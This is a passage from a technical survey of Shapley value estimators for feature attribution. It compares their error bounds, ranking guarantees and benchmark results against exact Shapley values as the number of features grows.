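| Spearman at 10 features, $m$ = 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Spearman at 100 features, $m$ = 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Spearman at 784 features, $m$ = 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Budget that keeps it at 0.99 | $100d$ | $10d^2$ | $d^3$ |

For 784 features, the three budgets in the last row are 78,400, about 6 million and about 480 million evaluations. The number of features is therefore a poor predictor of rank agreement unless we also know how $s/t$ changes with it.

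### How far to trust the illustration

Several of the assumptions are only roughly true. The conversion to Spearman assumes a long list of features, and with ten features the expected value is nearer 0.98 than 0.99. The errors are not quite independent, because the credits in each order add up to a fixed total, but this has little effect with more than a handful of features. Real features also differ in $s$, and the estimate for a feature with strong interactions will be noisier than those for other features.

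The least realistic assumption is probably that Shapley values are normally distributed. Many models have a few large values and a long tail near zero, and noise in the ranking of that tail can make the Spearman correlation much lower than the formula gives. The errors are close to normal only if they average over many feature orders, and 1.3 is far too few.

The assumption about errors is better supported for KernelSHAP when it samples a reasonable number of coalitions. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, proved that its estimates become normally distributed around the exact values, with errors that shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sampled coalitions. This confirmed a conjecture by Covert and Lee. They checked the result on a game with four features, using 1,000 repeated runs at each of five sample sizes from 256 to 65,536, and the predicted errors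 were already accurate at 256. KernelSHAP therefore has the same kind of noise as permutation sampling, but the size of the noise depends on the game differently. Paired sampling changes this dependence again, because it cancels errors from interactions between two features.

### The LeverageSHAP guarantee

A proved bound needs none of these assumptions about normality. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, introduced LeverageSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP with a different way of choosing coalitions. A leverage score measures how much influence one data point can have on a regression. Computing it for every coalition would normally take exponential time, but Musco and Witter showed that the score of a coalition $S$ is simply $1/\binom{d}{|S|}$. Sampling by this score is easy:

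1. Pick a coalition size between 1 and $d-1$, with equal probability for each size.
2. Pick a coalition of that size at random and add its complement, without repeating any coalition.
The rest works as in KernelSHAP, with regression weights that correct for the new sampling. KernelSHAP itself favours very small and very large coalitions more strongly than this.

The guarantee concerns $L(\phi)$, the weighted squared gap that KernelSHAP's regression minimises, taken over all coalitions instead of only the sampled ones. Musco and Witter proved that, with probability $1-\delta$,

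$$L(\hat\phi) \le (1+\varepsilon)\,L(\phi) \quad\text{for a budget of order}\quad d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

where $\phi$ is the exact Shapley values and $\hat\phi$ the estimates. For a fixed $\delta$, the budget is of order $d\log d$ plus $d/\varepsilon$. Going from 10 to 100 features multiplies the first term by 20 and the second by 10, which is far less than the growth in the number of coalitions. The result gives the order of growth only, so it does not say how many evaluations a particular prediction needs. *Adalina* (2026) brings the growth down to exactly linear for a related KernelSHAP estimator, with a budget of order $(d/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$ for accuracy $\varepsilon$.

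A near-minimal $L$ means that the estimates predict coalition values almost as well as the exact Shapley values do. Exact Shapley values may themselves predict them badly, as in the A, B, C game. To say something about the attributions, Musco and Witter derived a second bound:

$$\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2 \le \varepsilon\,\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$$

The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest achievable $L$ divided by a measure of how much the Shapley values vary. By Musco and Witter's algebra, that measure equals $t^2$. In the A, B, C game, $\gamma$ is 0.06/0.0022, or 27, the same as $(s/t)^2$. Both ratios compare the effect of interactions with the spread of the Shapley values. If $\gamma$ grows as features are added, $\varepsilon$ must shrink in proportion to hold the error constant, and the second term of the budget grows as $d\gamma$. The budget for permutation sampling is likewise proportional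 to $d(s/t)^2$. In Musco and Witter's experiments, the errors of all the regression methods rose with $\gamma$.

Neither bound limits the error in the ranking, because both sum squared errors over all features. Suppose one of 100 features has a Shapley value of 1 and the other 99 are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.01. If an estimate gets the first feature right but reverses the order of the other 99, its total squared error is only 0.3% of the sum of the squared Shapley values. Its Pearson correlation with the exact values is 0.998, but its Spearman correlation is -0.94. For comparison, at ten evaluations per feature, the median relative squared error of LeverageSHAP was 0.9% on Communities, the dataset where it did worst. An estimate with an error that small can still rank the features with small Shapley values incorrectly.

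A guarantee on relative error would more tightly limit the error for features with small Shapley values. However, Musco and Witter point out that estimating Shapley values to within a fixed relative error is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm that works for every game is very unlikely to exist.

Practical stopping rules can also miss poor ranking among features with similar values. Covert and Lee suggest sampling until the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the range between the highest and lowest estimates, a noise-to-spread ratio much like the one in the illustration. In the example with 100 features, a 1% threshold would stop sampling at a standard error of about 0.01. That is as large as the whole range of the other 99 features, and the Spearman correlation among them would be below 0.3.

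Explicitly fitting interactions reduces the gap that the regression leaves, but it needs a larger budget. Fumagalli and colleagues restate the LeverageSHAP guarantee for a regression that includes interaction terms, replacing $d$ with the number of terms. For 100 features, including every pair raises the number of terms from 100 to 5,050. The budget required for the guarantee then grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

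### Guarantees for the ranking itself

A guarantee on ranks has to take account of the gaps between Shapley values. The simplest kind first bounds the error of every estimate and then compares it with a gap. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) applies this to a game whose players are pieces of context for a language model, but the argument holds for features too. If the value function stays between 0 and $B$, then after $M$ random orders, with probability $1-\delta$, no estimate is off by more than

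$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d/\delta)}{M}}$$

The top $k$ is correct if this error is less than half the gap $\Delta$ between the $k$-th and the next Shapley value, so $M$ must exceed $8B^2\ln(2d/\delta)/\Delta^2$. With $B = 1$, a gap of 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 480,000 orders for 10 features and 660,000 for 100. Going from 10 to 100 features therefore requires only about 40% more orders, although each order requires ten times as many evaluations. Halving the gap quadruples the number of orders.

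These numbers are so high partly because the bound assumes that contributions vary as much as possible. Methods that measure the actual variance need far fewer samples, and they can focus their sampling on the features whose position is uncertain. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for credit decisions, where US law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons. The method looks for the $k$ features with the highest Shapley values, in any order. It may include a feature outside the true top $k$ if that feature's value is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the $k$-th highest, and it may fail with probability at most $\delta$.

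The straightforward approach samples until every feature's confidence interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. This wastes evaluations on features with highly variable contributions, since the number of samples a feature needs is proportional to its variance. In a credit example from the paper, one such feature was clearly in the top four early on, but the rule kept sampling it. Kariyappa and colleagues replaced the rule with a comparison at the boundary:

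1. Split the features into the current top $k$ and the rest.
2. In the top group, find the feature whose interval reaches lowest.
3. In the rest, find the feature whose interval reaches highest.
4. Stop if the second interval extends above the bottom of the first by no more than $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, sample more.

When the method can sample features separately, it uses the extra samples on the two features at the boundary. KernelSHAP estimates all features together, so it can use only the new stopping rule. Across common credit datasets, the changes reduced the number of samples and the running time by a factor of about five on average. The tolerance also limits the sampling needed for near-ties, because the method does not have to separate two features whose values differ by less than $\varepsilon$.

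To check the order within the top $K$, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME*, start at the top of the estimated ranking. They test whether each feature's value is significantly higher than the next one's and stop at the first pair that fails. If each test uses level $\alpha/2$ and the samples are large enough for the estimates to be roughly normal, the features that passed are in the correct order with probability at least $1-\alpha$. A result from multiple testing theory shows that no further correction for the number of tests is needed.

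Their algorithm RankSHAP also works out how many more samples a failed pair needs. If $\sigma_k^2$ and $\sigma_{k+1}^2$ are the variances of the two features' marginal contributions and $\hat\Delta_k$ is the estimated gap, each feature needs

$$n' = \left(\frac{c}{\hat\Delta_k}\right)^2(\sigma_k^2+\sigma_{k+1}^2)$$

random orders, where $c$ is the critical value of the test, about 1.96 for 95% confidence. If both standard deviations are 0.1, a gap of 0.01 takes about 770 orders and a gap of 0.001 about 77,000. The numbers double if the aim is for a second run to reproduce the ranking. For very close pairs the formula can demand an unreasonable number of orders. Goldwasser and Hooker suggest setting a maximum, but a user who reaches it may have to accept a shorter guaranteed list or a lower confidence level.

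Adding features tends to narrow the gaps between their Shapley values, but not evenly. If the values are normally distributed, the expected gap between the top two is 0.54 standard deviations with 10 features and 0.36 with 100, while the average gap between neighbours falls from 0.34 to 0.05. The number of sampled orderings needed to separate two features grows with the inverse square of the gap. If variances stay the same, going from 10 to 100 features means the top pair needs about twice as many orderings, and a pair with an average gap needs more than 40 times as many. A guarantee for the first few places can therefore remain practical with many features even when a guarantee for the complete ranking is not.

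A high Spearman correlation is a much weaker requirement than a fully correct ranking. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise correct ranking of 100 features lowers the correlation by only 0.000012, so a score of 0.95 does not guarantee that even the top two features are in the right order.

### ConfoundingSHAP: more covariates on a fixed budget

Two sets of simulations from 2026 vary the number of features directly, although neither reports rank correlations with exact Shapley values. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) studies confounders, variables that influence both whether a patient receives a treatment and how that patient fares. The players in its Shapley game are covariates, the measured characteristics of each patient. A coalition's value reflects how much bias remains in the estimated treatment effect after adjusting for only the covariates in that coalition.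 Evaluating each coalition requires new regressions, which limits how many can be used. Exact values for 11 covariates took seven and a half hours, while an estimate from 128 coalitions took 27 minutes.

The reference is the set of known true confounders in the simulated data, instead of exact Shapley values. The first score is the share of total absolute attribution that goes to true confounders. The second is precision at $k$, with covariates ranked by absolute attribution and $k$ set to the number of true confounders.

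Brockschmidt and colleagues compared three estimators, KernelSHAP, MSR and RegressionMSR, over an increasing number of covariates with a fixed budget of 1,024 evaluations. MSR uses every evaluation in the estimate of every feature, which Fumagalli and colleagues note increases variance. RegressionMSR first fits a simpler model to the sampled coalition values, then uses MSR to correct that model's errors. KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR recovered more of the true confounders than MSR did. They also gave true confounders substantially more of the attribution, and this difference widened as covariates were added.

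They then varied the budget with 25, 50, 75 and 100 covariates, 40% of which were confounders. Larger budgets improved both scores, especially with more covariates. At 200 covariates, the scores were still rising with the budget but remained lower than with fewer covariates. Both results fit the prediction that the budget must grow with $d$. A budget of 1,024 evaluations provides about 41 per covariate for 25 covariates and about 10 for 100.

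However, some of the decline in these simulations may come from weaker signals as well as from the larger number of covariates. The probability of treatment depends on the average of the squared confounders, so each confounder has a tenth of the weight when there are 10 and a fortieth when there are 40. The differences that the estimator has to detect therefore shrink as covariates are added, much as $t$ does in the less favourable columns of the table above.

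The results are also weak evidence of how well an estimator orders the whole list. All the confounders enter the simulated treatment and outcome in the same way, so their population Shapley values are equal, and the other covariates have values near zero. A Spearman correlation would mostly measure the order of features that are practically tied. Recovery of the confounders suits this design better, but it only tests whether the estimator separates two groups. A random ranking would recover 40% of the confounders on average.

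### QuadraSHAP: signal per feature or total signal

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, separate the number of features from the strength of the signal more carefully. Their method applies to product games, in which each feature $j$ has a factor $u_j$ and the value of a coalition is the product of its members' factors. Several common models have this form, including logistic regression when the output is expressed as odds. The Shapley value is then a single integral:

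$$\phi_i = (u_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}(1-q+q\,u_j)\,dq$$

The integrand is the average value of a coalition that includes each of the other features with probability $q$. The integral can be computed as a weighted sum of the integrand at a few values of $q$, called nodes. The sum is exact with $d/2$ nodes (rounded up), and with fewer nodes it is an approximation with a known error bound.

Mohammadi and colleagues measured how many nodes it took to bring every feature's error below $10^{-6}$. They fitted models with 50 to 1,000 features, 30% of which were informative, and explained 100 inputs for each combination of model and number of features. In the main experiment, every informative feature had a coefficient of size 0.20, so the total signal, measured as the sum of squared coefficients, rose from 1.2 at 100 features to 12 at 1,000. In a control experiment, they reduced the coefficients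 as they added features, which kept the total at 1.2.

The table gives median numbers of nodes at 1,000 features. The observed number is the smallest that was enough, and the certified number is the one that the error limit guarantees in advance will be enough.

| Model | Observed, fixed signal per feature | Observed, fixed total signal | Certified, fixed signal per feature | Certified, fixed total signal |
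|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson regression | 7 | 4 | 24 | 13 |
| Logistic regression | 10 | 5 | 43 | 23 |
| Naive Bayes | 7 | 5 | 30 | 18 |

All of these are far below the 500 nodes needed for an exact result. Holding the total signal fixed cut the number of nodes by roughly a third to a half, so part of the growth in the main experiment came from the extra signal. For a fourth model, a kernel regression whose kernel widened as features were added, the certified number of nodes stayed at four or five throughout. Mohammadi and colleagues caution that they refitted the models for each number of features, so the control does not completely isolate the effect of the number of features.

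The number of nodes needed measures how hard it is to reach a fixed absolute error, which is different from how hard it is to rank the features. If the total signal stays fixed as the number of features grows, an error of $10^{-6}$ is easier to reach partly because each feature's attribution is smaller. This does not make ranking easier, because the gaps between attributions shrink as well.

The structure of the game does allow a prediction about ranks. When feature $i$ joins a coalition $S$, it contributes $(u_i-1)\,v(S)$, so its contributions vary between orders only because $v(S)$ does. The logarithm of $v(S)$ is a sum with one term for each member of $S$. If the total signal is fixed, that sum varies about as much with 1,000 features as with 100, so $s$ and $t$ should shrink together. Permutation sampling would then need a budget roughly proportional to the number of features. If the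 signal per feature is fixed, $v(S)$ varies over a wider range as features are added, so $s/t$ rises and the budget has to grow faster than the number of features.

Another control kept the models and inputs the same but changed the game by replacing absent features with values from eight training samples instead of zeros. At 1,000 features, this raised the observed number of nodes for logistic regression from 10 to 15. The difficulty of an estimate thus depends on the rule for replacing absent features as well as on the total number of features.

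For models of this kind, exact Shapley values can be computed for far more features than enumeration allows. Mohammadi and colleagues computed them for a survival model with 396,065 features in about five minutes per patient. They also tested KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP, which samples contributions one feature at a time, on text classifiers with 5,000 features. They set both estimators to 1,000 samples per explanation and compared the results with a QuadraSHAP calculation accurate to about machine precision.

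Both KernelSHAP and SamplingSHAP were inaccurate at this budget. The largest error on any feature was typically 10% to 43% of the largest attribution in the text for KernelSHAP and 16% to 84% for SamplingSHAP, depending on the dataset. KernelSHAP did better on 61 of the 80 texts. KernelSHAP's overall error relative to the size of the attributions ranged from 0.18 to 0.49. If the errors were independent noise, that would correspond to a Pearson correlation between about 0.90 and 0.98, which looks much better than the individual errors do. Many of the 5,000 features are words that appear neither in the explained text nor in the 30 background texts, and their Shapley values are exactly zero, so the effective number of features was well below 5,000. A Spearman correlation over all 5,000 would have depended heavily on how it handled the ties among these zeros.

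## Benchmarks with exact Shapley values, from 8 to 101 features

Benchmarks on trained models measure how accurate the estimators are on value functions that were not designed for convenience. Two benchmarks from 2026 have exact Shapley values for every game, which here means one model trained on one dataset. The PolySHAP benchmark of Fumagalli and colleagues covers 15 games with 8 to 101 features. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, which introduces OddSHAP, covers eight games with 14 to 101 features. The results in both cover 30 predictions per game.

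### Where the exact values come from

The image and text games are small enough to enumerate every coalition. In the text game, DistilBERT, a small language model, classifies a 14-token excerpt from a film review as positive or negative, which gives 16,384 coalitions. The open-source library shapiq provides precomputed coalition values for most of these games, so researchers can test a new estimator without rerunning the networks.

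For tabular data, both benchmarks use decision trees and TreeSHAP. An input passes through a series of splits to a leaf, whose value is the tree's output. An ensemble adds or averages the outputs of many trees, so by linearity its Shapley values are sums of contributions from individual leaves. Each leaf depends only on the features tested on the path to it. In a tree of depth ten, that is at most ten features, even if the dataset has 101.

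Take the marginal rule with a single background row, whose values replace those of absent features. Suppose $a$ features on a leaf's path lead towards the leaf only with the explained input's values, and $b$ features lead towards it only with the background row's values. The remaining features on the path lead there either way. The model then reaches the leaf only if all of the first $a$ features are known and all of the other $b$ are absent. If the leaf's number is $w$, the Shapley values for this small game are

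$$\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\,w \quad\text{and}\quad -\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}\,w$$

for each feature in the group of $a$ and the group of $b$ respectively. A leaf worth 0.9 with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$ gives 0.15 to each of the two features that lead to it and -0.30 to the one that leads away. Adding these shares over all leaves and averaging over the background rows gives exact values without listing any coalitions.

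The PolySHAP and OddSHAP benchmarks both have a game called Crime with 101 features, but the two games have different exact Shapley values. In the PolySHAP benchmark, Fumagalli and colleagues used random forests of ten trees and path-dependent TreeSHAP, which needs no background rows. At a split on an absent feature, this version follows both branches and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. The OddSHAP benchmark used the marginal rule with 50 background rows on boosted trees, which are trained one after another to correct earlier errors. LeverageSHAP's MSE on Crime was higher in the OddSHAP benchmark (0.75 with 11,126 evaluations) than in the PolySHAP benchmark (0.57 with 6,188), despite the larger number of evaluations.

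Every game with more than 16 players in these benchmarks explains a tree model. The PolySHAP games divide as follows, with the number of players in brackets:

| Model | Games | Exact values from |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | ViT9 (9), ResNet18 (14), DistilBERT (14), ViT16 (16), CIFAR10 (16) | Enumeration |
| Random forests, up to 15 features | Housing (8), Bike (12), Forest (13), Adult (14), Estate (15) | TreeSHAP |
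| Random forests, 30 or more features | Cancer (30), CG60 (60), IL60 (60), NHANES (79), Crime (101) | TreeSHAP |

CG60 and IL60 are synthetic datasets, one with correlated groups of features and one with independent features. The others are real.

### PolySHAP: adding interactions to KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP approximates a game with one coefficient per feature. PolySHAP adds coefficients for groups of features, and a group's coefficient counts only when all its members are present. The method has three steps:

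1. Choose the groups. 2-PolySHAP uses all pairs, and 3-PolySHAP uses all pairs and triples.
2. Evaluate $v$ for a sample of coalitions and fit all the coefficients with KernelSHAP's weighted regression.
3. Split each group's coefficient equally among its members.

If $c_i$ is the coefficient of feature $i$ and $c_T$ that of group $T$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = c_i + \sum_{T \ni i}\frac{c_T}{|T|}$$

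In the A, B, C game, adding a coefficient for the pair {A, B} is enough to reproduce every coalition's value, so 2-PolySHAP returns the exact Shapley values. Most games have interactions that the chosen groups leave out, but Fumagalli and colleagues proved that the estimates converge to the exact values for any choice of groups.

The cost is the number of coefficients, because the regression needs more evaluations than coefficients:

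| Features | Coefficients with all pairs | Coefficients with all pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 105 | 469 |
| 30 | 465 | 4,525 |
| 60 | 1,830 | 36,050 |
| 79 | 3,160 | 82,239 |
| 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 |

The benchmark's largest budget was 20,000 evaluations, enough for all triples at 30 features but not at 60, so Fumagalli and colleagues could include only some of the triples in the larger games. They compared PolySHAP with permutation sampling, KernelSHAP, RegressionMSR and several other estimators, using MSE, precision at 5 and Spearman correlation.

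Adding interactions generally lowered the MSE when the budget allowed them. The differences in precision at 5 were less clear, which Fumagalli and colleagues attribute to the regression minimising squared error without regard to ranking. Precision at 5 was very good for the small tabular games. The image and text games, and the games with 60 or more features, needed more evaluations to reach a similar level. One of the image games, ViT9, has only nine players, so the number of features was not the only source of difficulty.

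Spearman correlation also improved in the smaller games when PolySHAP included interactions. With 60 or more features, however, the competing estimators had clearly higher correlations than PolySHAP, although PolySHAP did very well on precision at 5. Fumagalli and colleagues conjecture that features with small Shapley values account for most of the difference.

Judging by the reported errors, overfitting may be a further cause. The error comparison for NHANES, a health survey with 79 features, used 3,174 evaluations, barely more than the 3,160 coefficients of 2-PolySHAP. A regression with so few evaluations per coefficient overfits the sampled coalitions. Without paired sampling, 2-PolySHAP's mean MSE was 0.24, compared with 0.012 for KernelSHAP and 0.0005 for RegressionMSR. Including only half the feature pairs reduced 2-PolySHAP's MSE to 0.005. Overfitting is compatible with the conjecture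 about small values, because errors of similar size in every estimate will reorder many small values before they displace a feature from the top five.

The poor Spearman results apparently come from runs without paired sampling. Fumagalli and colleagues report that PolySHAP and RegressionMSR had the best Spearman correlations when paired sampling was used. The reversal at 60 features is therefore evidence about PolySHAP without paired sampling, and it does not show that rank agreement must be low in games of that size.

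### Why paired sampling helps

Why paired sampling improves the estimates so much was unclear until recently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* explains it by splitting the value function into two parts, where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(S^c)}{2}, \qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(S^c)}{2}$$

The odd part changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and the even part stays the same. Only the odd part affects the Shapley values. To see this, collect the terms of the Shapley formula by coalition. Feature $i$ is in exactly one of $S$ and $S^c$, and the formula gives these two coalitions weights of equal size and opposite sign. For feature A in the three-feature game, this gives

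$$\phi_A = \tfrac13(1.0-0)+\tfrac13(0.6-1.0)+\tfrac16(0.6-0.4)+\tfrac16(1.0-0.6)=0.3$$

Each bracket is the value of a coalition that contains A minus the value of its complement. The second bracket, for example, is the value of {A} minus the value of {B, C}. Adding 5 to both values would change the game a great deal but leave A's Shapley value at 0.3.

Ordinary KernelSHAP wastes effort on the even part. Its regression tries to fit whole coalition values, and if a coalition appears in the sample without its complement, the even part can shift the coefficients. Pairing prevents this. If the fit misses $S$ by $e + o$, where $e$ is the error in the even part and $o$ the error in the odd part, it misses $S^c$ by $e - o$. The two squared errors add up to

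$$(e+o)^2+(e-o)^2=2e^2+2o^2$$

No term mixes $e$ and $o$, so the regression fits the two parts separately, and the even part cannot affect the Shapley estimates.

In the A, B, C game, one pair is enough to find A's value. The value of {A} minus the value of {B, C} is -0.4, so the regression sets $\phi_A - \phi_B - \phi_C = -0.4$. The three coefficients must also add up to 1.0, which gives $\phi_A = 0.3$ exactly. A second pair gives the values of B and C. Ordinary sampling would generally need all six coalitions of one or two features to find all three values exactly.

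This works because the game has no interactions among three or more features. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP is exact for any such game once the sample determines all the coefficients. Fumagalli and colleagues extended the result to games with interactions of any order. They showed that KernelSHAP and 2-PolySHAP give identical estimates from the same paired sample, provided it has enough coalitions to fit 2-PolySHAP. KernelSHAP therefore accounts for every pair term without fitting any, and it can run with far fewer evaluations than 2-PolySHAP.

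They also noticed that paired 3-PolySHAP and 4-PolySHAP gave the same estimates, and conjectured that this holds for every odd order and the next even one. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves the conjecture by rewriting the game as a weighted sum of the functions

$$\chi_T(S)=(-1)^{|S\cap T|}$$

with one function for each group $T$. Replacing $S$ with its complement flips the sign of $\chi_T$ if $T$ has an odd number of members and leaves it unchanged otherwise. Going from triples to groups of four therefore adds only even functions, which have no effect on the Shapley values.

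In the PolySHAP benchmark, pairing reduced KernelSHAP's mean MSE by a factor of 4 to 21 in the tabular games, but only by a factor of 1.5 to 3 in the image and text games. Pairing does not remove errors from interactions among three or any other odd number of features, so it should help less where those interactions are strong. It also yields only $m/2$ independent comparisons from a budget of $m$ evaluations, so it is not guaranteed to help. It did help on every dataset in OddSHAP's tests with 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 evaluations.

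### Eight datasets at about 100 evaluations per feature

OddSHAP uses the same insight to choose which interactions to fit:

1. Sample coalitions in pairs.
2. Fit boosted trees that predict a coalition's value from which features are present, and find the interactions of odd order that matter most in those trees.
3. Run the regression with one coefficient per feature plus the selected interactions, allowing ten evaluations per coefficient.

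On Crime, a budget of 11,126 evaluations allows about 1,100 coefficients, roughly 1,000 of them for interactions. There are 166,650 possible triples alone, so it matters which interactions are selected. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and uses the Shapley values of the fitted trees.

In these benchmarks, the simpler model that RegressionMSR fits first is also an ensemble of boosted trees. TreeSHAP computes the Shapley values of those trees, and RegressionMSR then corrects these estimates by sampling. Without the correction, the estimates could remain wrong even after evaluating every coalition. In the OddSHAP benchmark, the correction reduced the mean MSE by a factor of about 12 on DistilBERT, but only 1.4 on Cancer.

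The table below gives the mean MSE of four estimators, in millionths. LeverageSHAP is in effect OddSHAP without the interactions.

| Game | Features | Evaluations per feature | Permutation sampling | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 103 | 620 | 77 | 31 | 46 |
| Estate | 15 | 115 | 5,300 | 340 | 13 | 0.51 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 107 | 120 | 35 | 10 | 13 |
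| Cancer | 30 | 76 | 110 | 32 | 300 | 4.2 |
| IL60 | 60 | 92 | 130 | 26 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| CG60 | 60 | 92 | 140 | 25 | 76 | 6.2 |
| NHANES | 79 | 74 | 3,500 | 620 | 240 | 58 |
| Crime | 101 | 110 | 2,700,000 | 750,000 | 560,000 | 130,000 |

The errors do not rise steadily with the number of features. LeverageSHAP had a larger error with 14 features than with 60. Estate and ViT16 differ by one feature, but LeverageSHAP's error on ViT16 was a tenth of its error on Estate, while OddSHAP's was 25 times as large.

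The jump in error on Crime, which has 101 features, probably reflects the scale of the model's output rather than a collapse in accuracy. If that output were a probability, every Shapley value would lie between -1 and 1, and permutation sampling could hardly have a mean squared error of 2.7. Dividing the output by 100 would reduce LeverageSHAP's error on Crime to 75 millionths, about the same as on DistilBERT, without changing any ranking. We therefore can't tell from raw squared errors on different datasets whether estimation gets harder as features are added. Dividing by the sum of squared Shapley values, as Musco and Witter did, removes the effect of scale, but the OddSHAP table does not include this normalized error.

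The ratio of two estimators' errors on the same game has no units. LeverageSHAP's error was between 3 and 16 times smaller than permutation sampling's, with no trend as the number of features grew. OddSHAP's error was smaller than LeverageSHAP's by a factor of 1.7 on DistilBERT, about 670 on Estate, 16 on IL60 and 6 on Crime, again with no trend. These ratios cannot be converted into rank correlations without knowing how far apart the exact values are, and the benchmark includes no rank correlations.

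### What tree models make easy

Fumagalli and colleagues point out that RegressionMSR has an inherent advantage in their tabular games, because it fits trees to games that come from trees. Their tables give only a rough idea of the size of this advantage. RegressionMSR's mean MSE was between 2 and 380 times smaller than that of paired KernelSHAP in the five forest games with up to 15 features, but only 2 to 9 times smaller in four image and text games.

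However, 3-PolySHAP benefited even more, although it fits no trees. Its error was 50 to 11,000 times smaller than KernelSHAP's in the same five forest games, but at most 3 times smaller in the image and text games, where RegressionMSR had the lowest error. Fitting the same type of model as the one being explained therefore accounts for only part of the advantage in tree games. Any method that captures interactions among a few features at a time also seems to do well in them.

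The OddSHAP benchmark supports this explanation. It used 100,000 evaluations to estimate how much of each game comes from interactions of each order. Interactions among more than five features were negligible in the tree games but substantial in DistilBERT and ViT16. The benchmark also includes an estimator by Zhou and co-workers that treats all interactions among five or more features as zero. On Cancer, this estimator's mean MSE was about a seventh of OddSHAP's. On DistilBERT and ViT16, it was 35 and 41 times OddSHAP's, and higher than plain permutation sampling's.

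A similar reservation applies to OddSHAP, which uses trees to select interactions. It had a lower error than RegressionMSR in all six tree games but a slightly higher error in both neural network games. Its lead with 30 or more features therefore comes entirely from tree models and might not hold for a neural network with 100 inputs.

RegressionMSR does not always work well with trees, either. On CG60 in the PolySHAP benchmark, with paired sampling, RegressionMSR's mean MSE was about six times KernelSHAP's and four times permutation sampling's. Fumagalli and colleagues say this is because that game is hard to approximate with the fitted trees.

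### At most 512 evaluations

A hundred evaluations per feature are practical when each one is a quick model prediction. But some games require retraining a model for every coalition, and then even a few hundred evaluations may take too much compute. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) tests estimators with at most 512 evaluations on 15 games with 8 to 101 players. In nine games, the players are features, portions of training data or training settings, and a coalition's value is the performance of a learning method that uses only the players in that coalition. The other six games explain single predictions.

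Most estimators draw coalitions from a fixed distribution and treat all coalitions of the same size alike. ShaplEIG instead chooses each coalition in the light of earlier results:

1. Evaluate $d + 1$ randomly drawn coalitions.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value of every other coalition and states how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that coalitions with similar members have similar values, and it learns how much each player matters to that similarity.
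3. Evaluate the coalition that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values of all players together.
4. Update the model and repeat from step 3.

This should help most when interactions involve only some of the players, because the method can then concentrate on coalitions that separate them. ShaplEIG had the lowest MSE, or close to it, at nearly every budget in every game. RegressionMSR was the only established competitor that sometimes matched it.

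Part of the gain comes from the Gaussian process itself. When Rundel and colleagues fitted the same kind of model to coalitions drawn with LeverageSHAP's distribution, the results were sometimes close to ShaplEIG's. In the three largest games, simpler ways of choosing coalitions did slightly better than ShaplEIG for roughly the first 100 steps. Choosing the coalition with the most uncertain value, a common strategy in experimental design, often did worse than choosing at random. Evaluating a coalition whose value is very uncertain can still provide little information about the Shapley values.

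The method is slow, so it is worthwhile only when evaluations are themselves slow. Refitting the Gaussian process took up to about two minutes per step with 16 or fewer players and up to about 25 minutes with around 100, although Rundel and colleagues did not refit at every step in the larger games.

With a budget of 512 evaluations, the method can evaluate all 256 coalitions of an eight-player game and return exact values, but with 101 players it has only about five evaluations per player. Rundel and colleagues measured only the MSE, so their results don't show how well the method ranks the players in the larger game.

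### Accuracy on all features and accuracy on the top k

Kolpaczki and colleagues found that estimators with a low average error are not always good at finding the most important features, and vice versa. They recommend choosing an estimator for the task at hand.

Their theory shows how large the difference can be. Suppose feature $i$ has a higher Shapley value than feature $j$, and an estimator averages $M$ sampled contributions for each. If the averages are roughly normal, the probability that it puts them in the wrong order is

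$$\Phi\!\left(-\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\phi_i-\phi_j}{\sigma_{i,j}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $\sigma_{i,j}$ is the standard deviation of the difference between their contributions in one round. Take a gap of 0.02, contributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 50 rounds. If the two features' contributions are independent, $\sigma_{i,j}$ is 0.14 and the order is wrong 16% of the time. If the contributions have a correlation of 0.75, $\sigma_{i,j}$ falls to 0.07 and the order is wrong only 2% of the time. Both estimators have the same expected MSE.

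Kolpaczki and colleagues' sampling method can obtain such correlations by using shared random coalitions, and needs $d + 1$ evaluations per round.

A greedy version of their method, like the method of Kariyappa and colleagues, concentrates on the boundary of the top $k$. In each round, it estimates the probability that each feature in the current top $k$ belongs below each feature outside it, and favours the pairs most likely to be in the wrong order. This can leave large errors in features far from the boundary, so a poor MSE or Spearman correlation would not count against the method if the aim is to find the top five.

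Precision at $k$ is hard to compare across games because the precision expected by chance depends on the number of features. Five features chosen at random have an expected precision at 5 of 0.63 in the Housing game, which has 8 features, but 0.05 in Crime, which has 101. A precision of 0.8 is therefore a modest improvement on chance in Housing and a very large one in Crime. Spearman correlation avoids this problem because a random ranking has an expected correlation of zero for any number of features.

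### What changes along with the number of features

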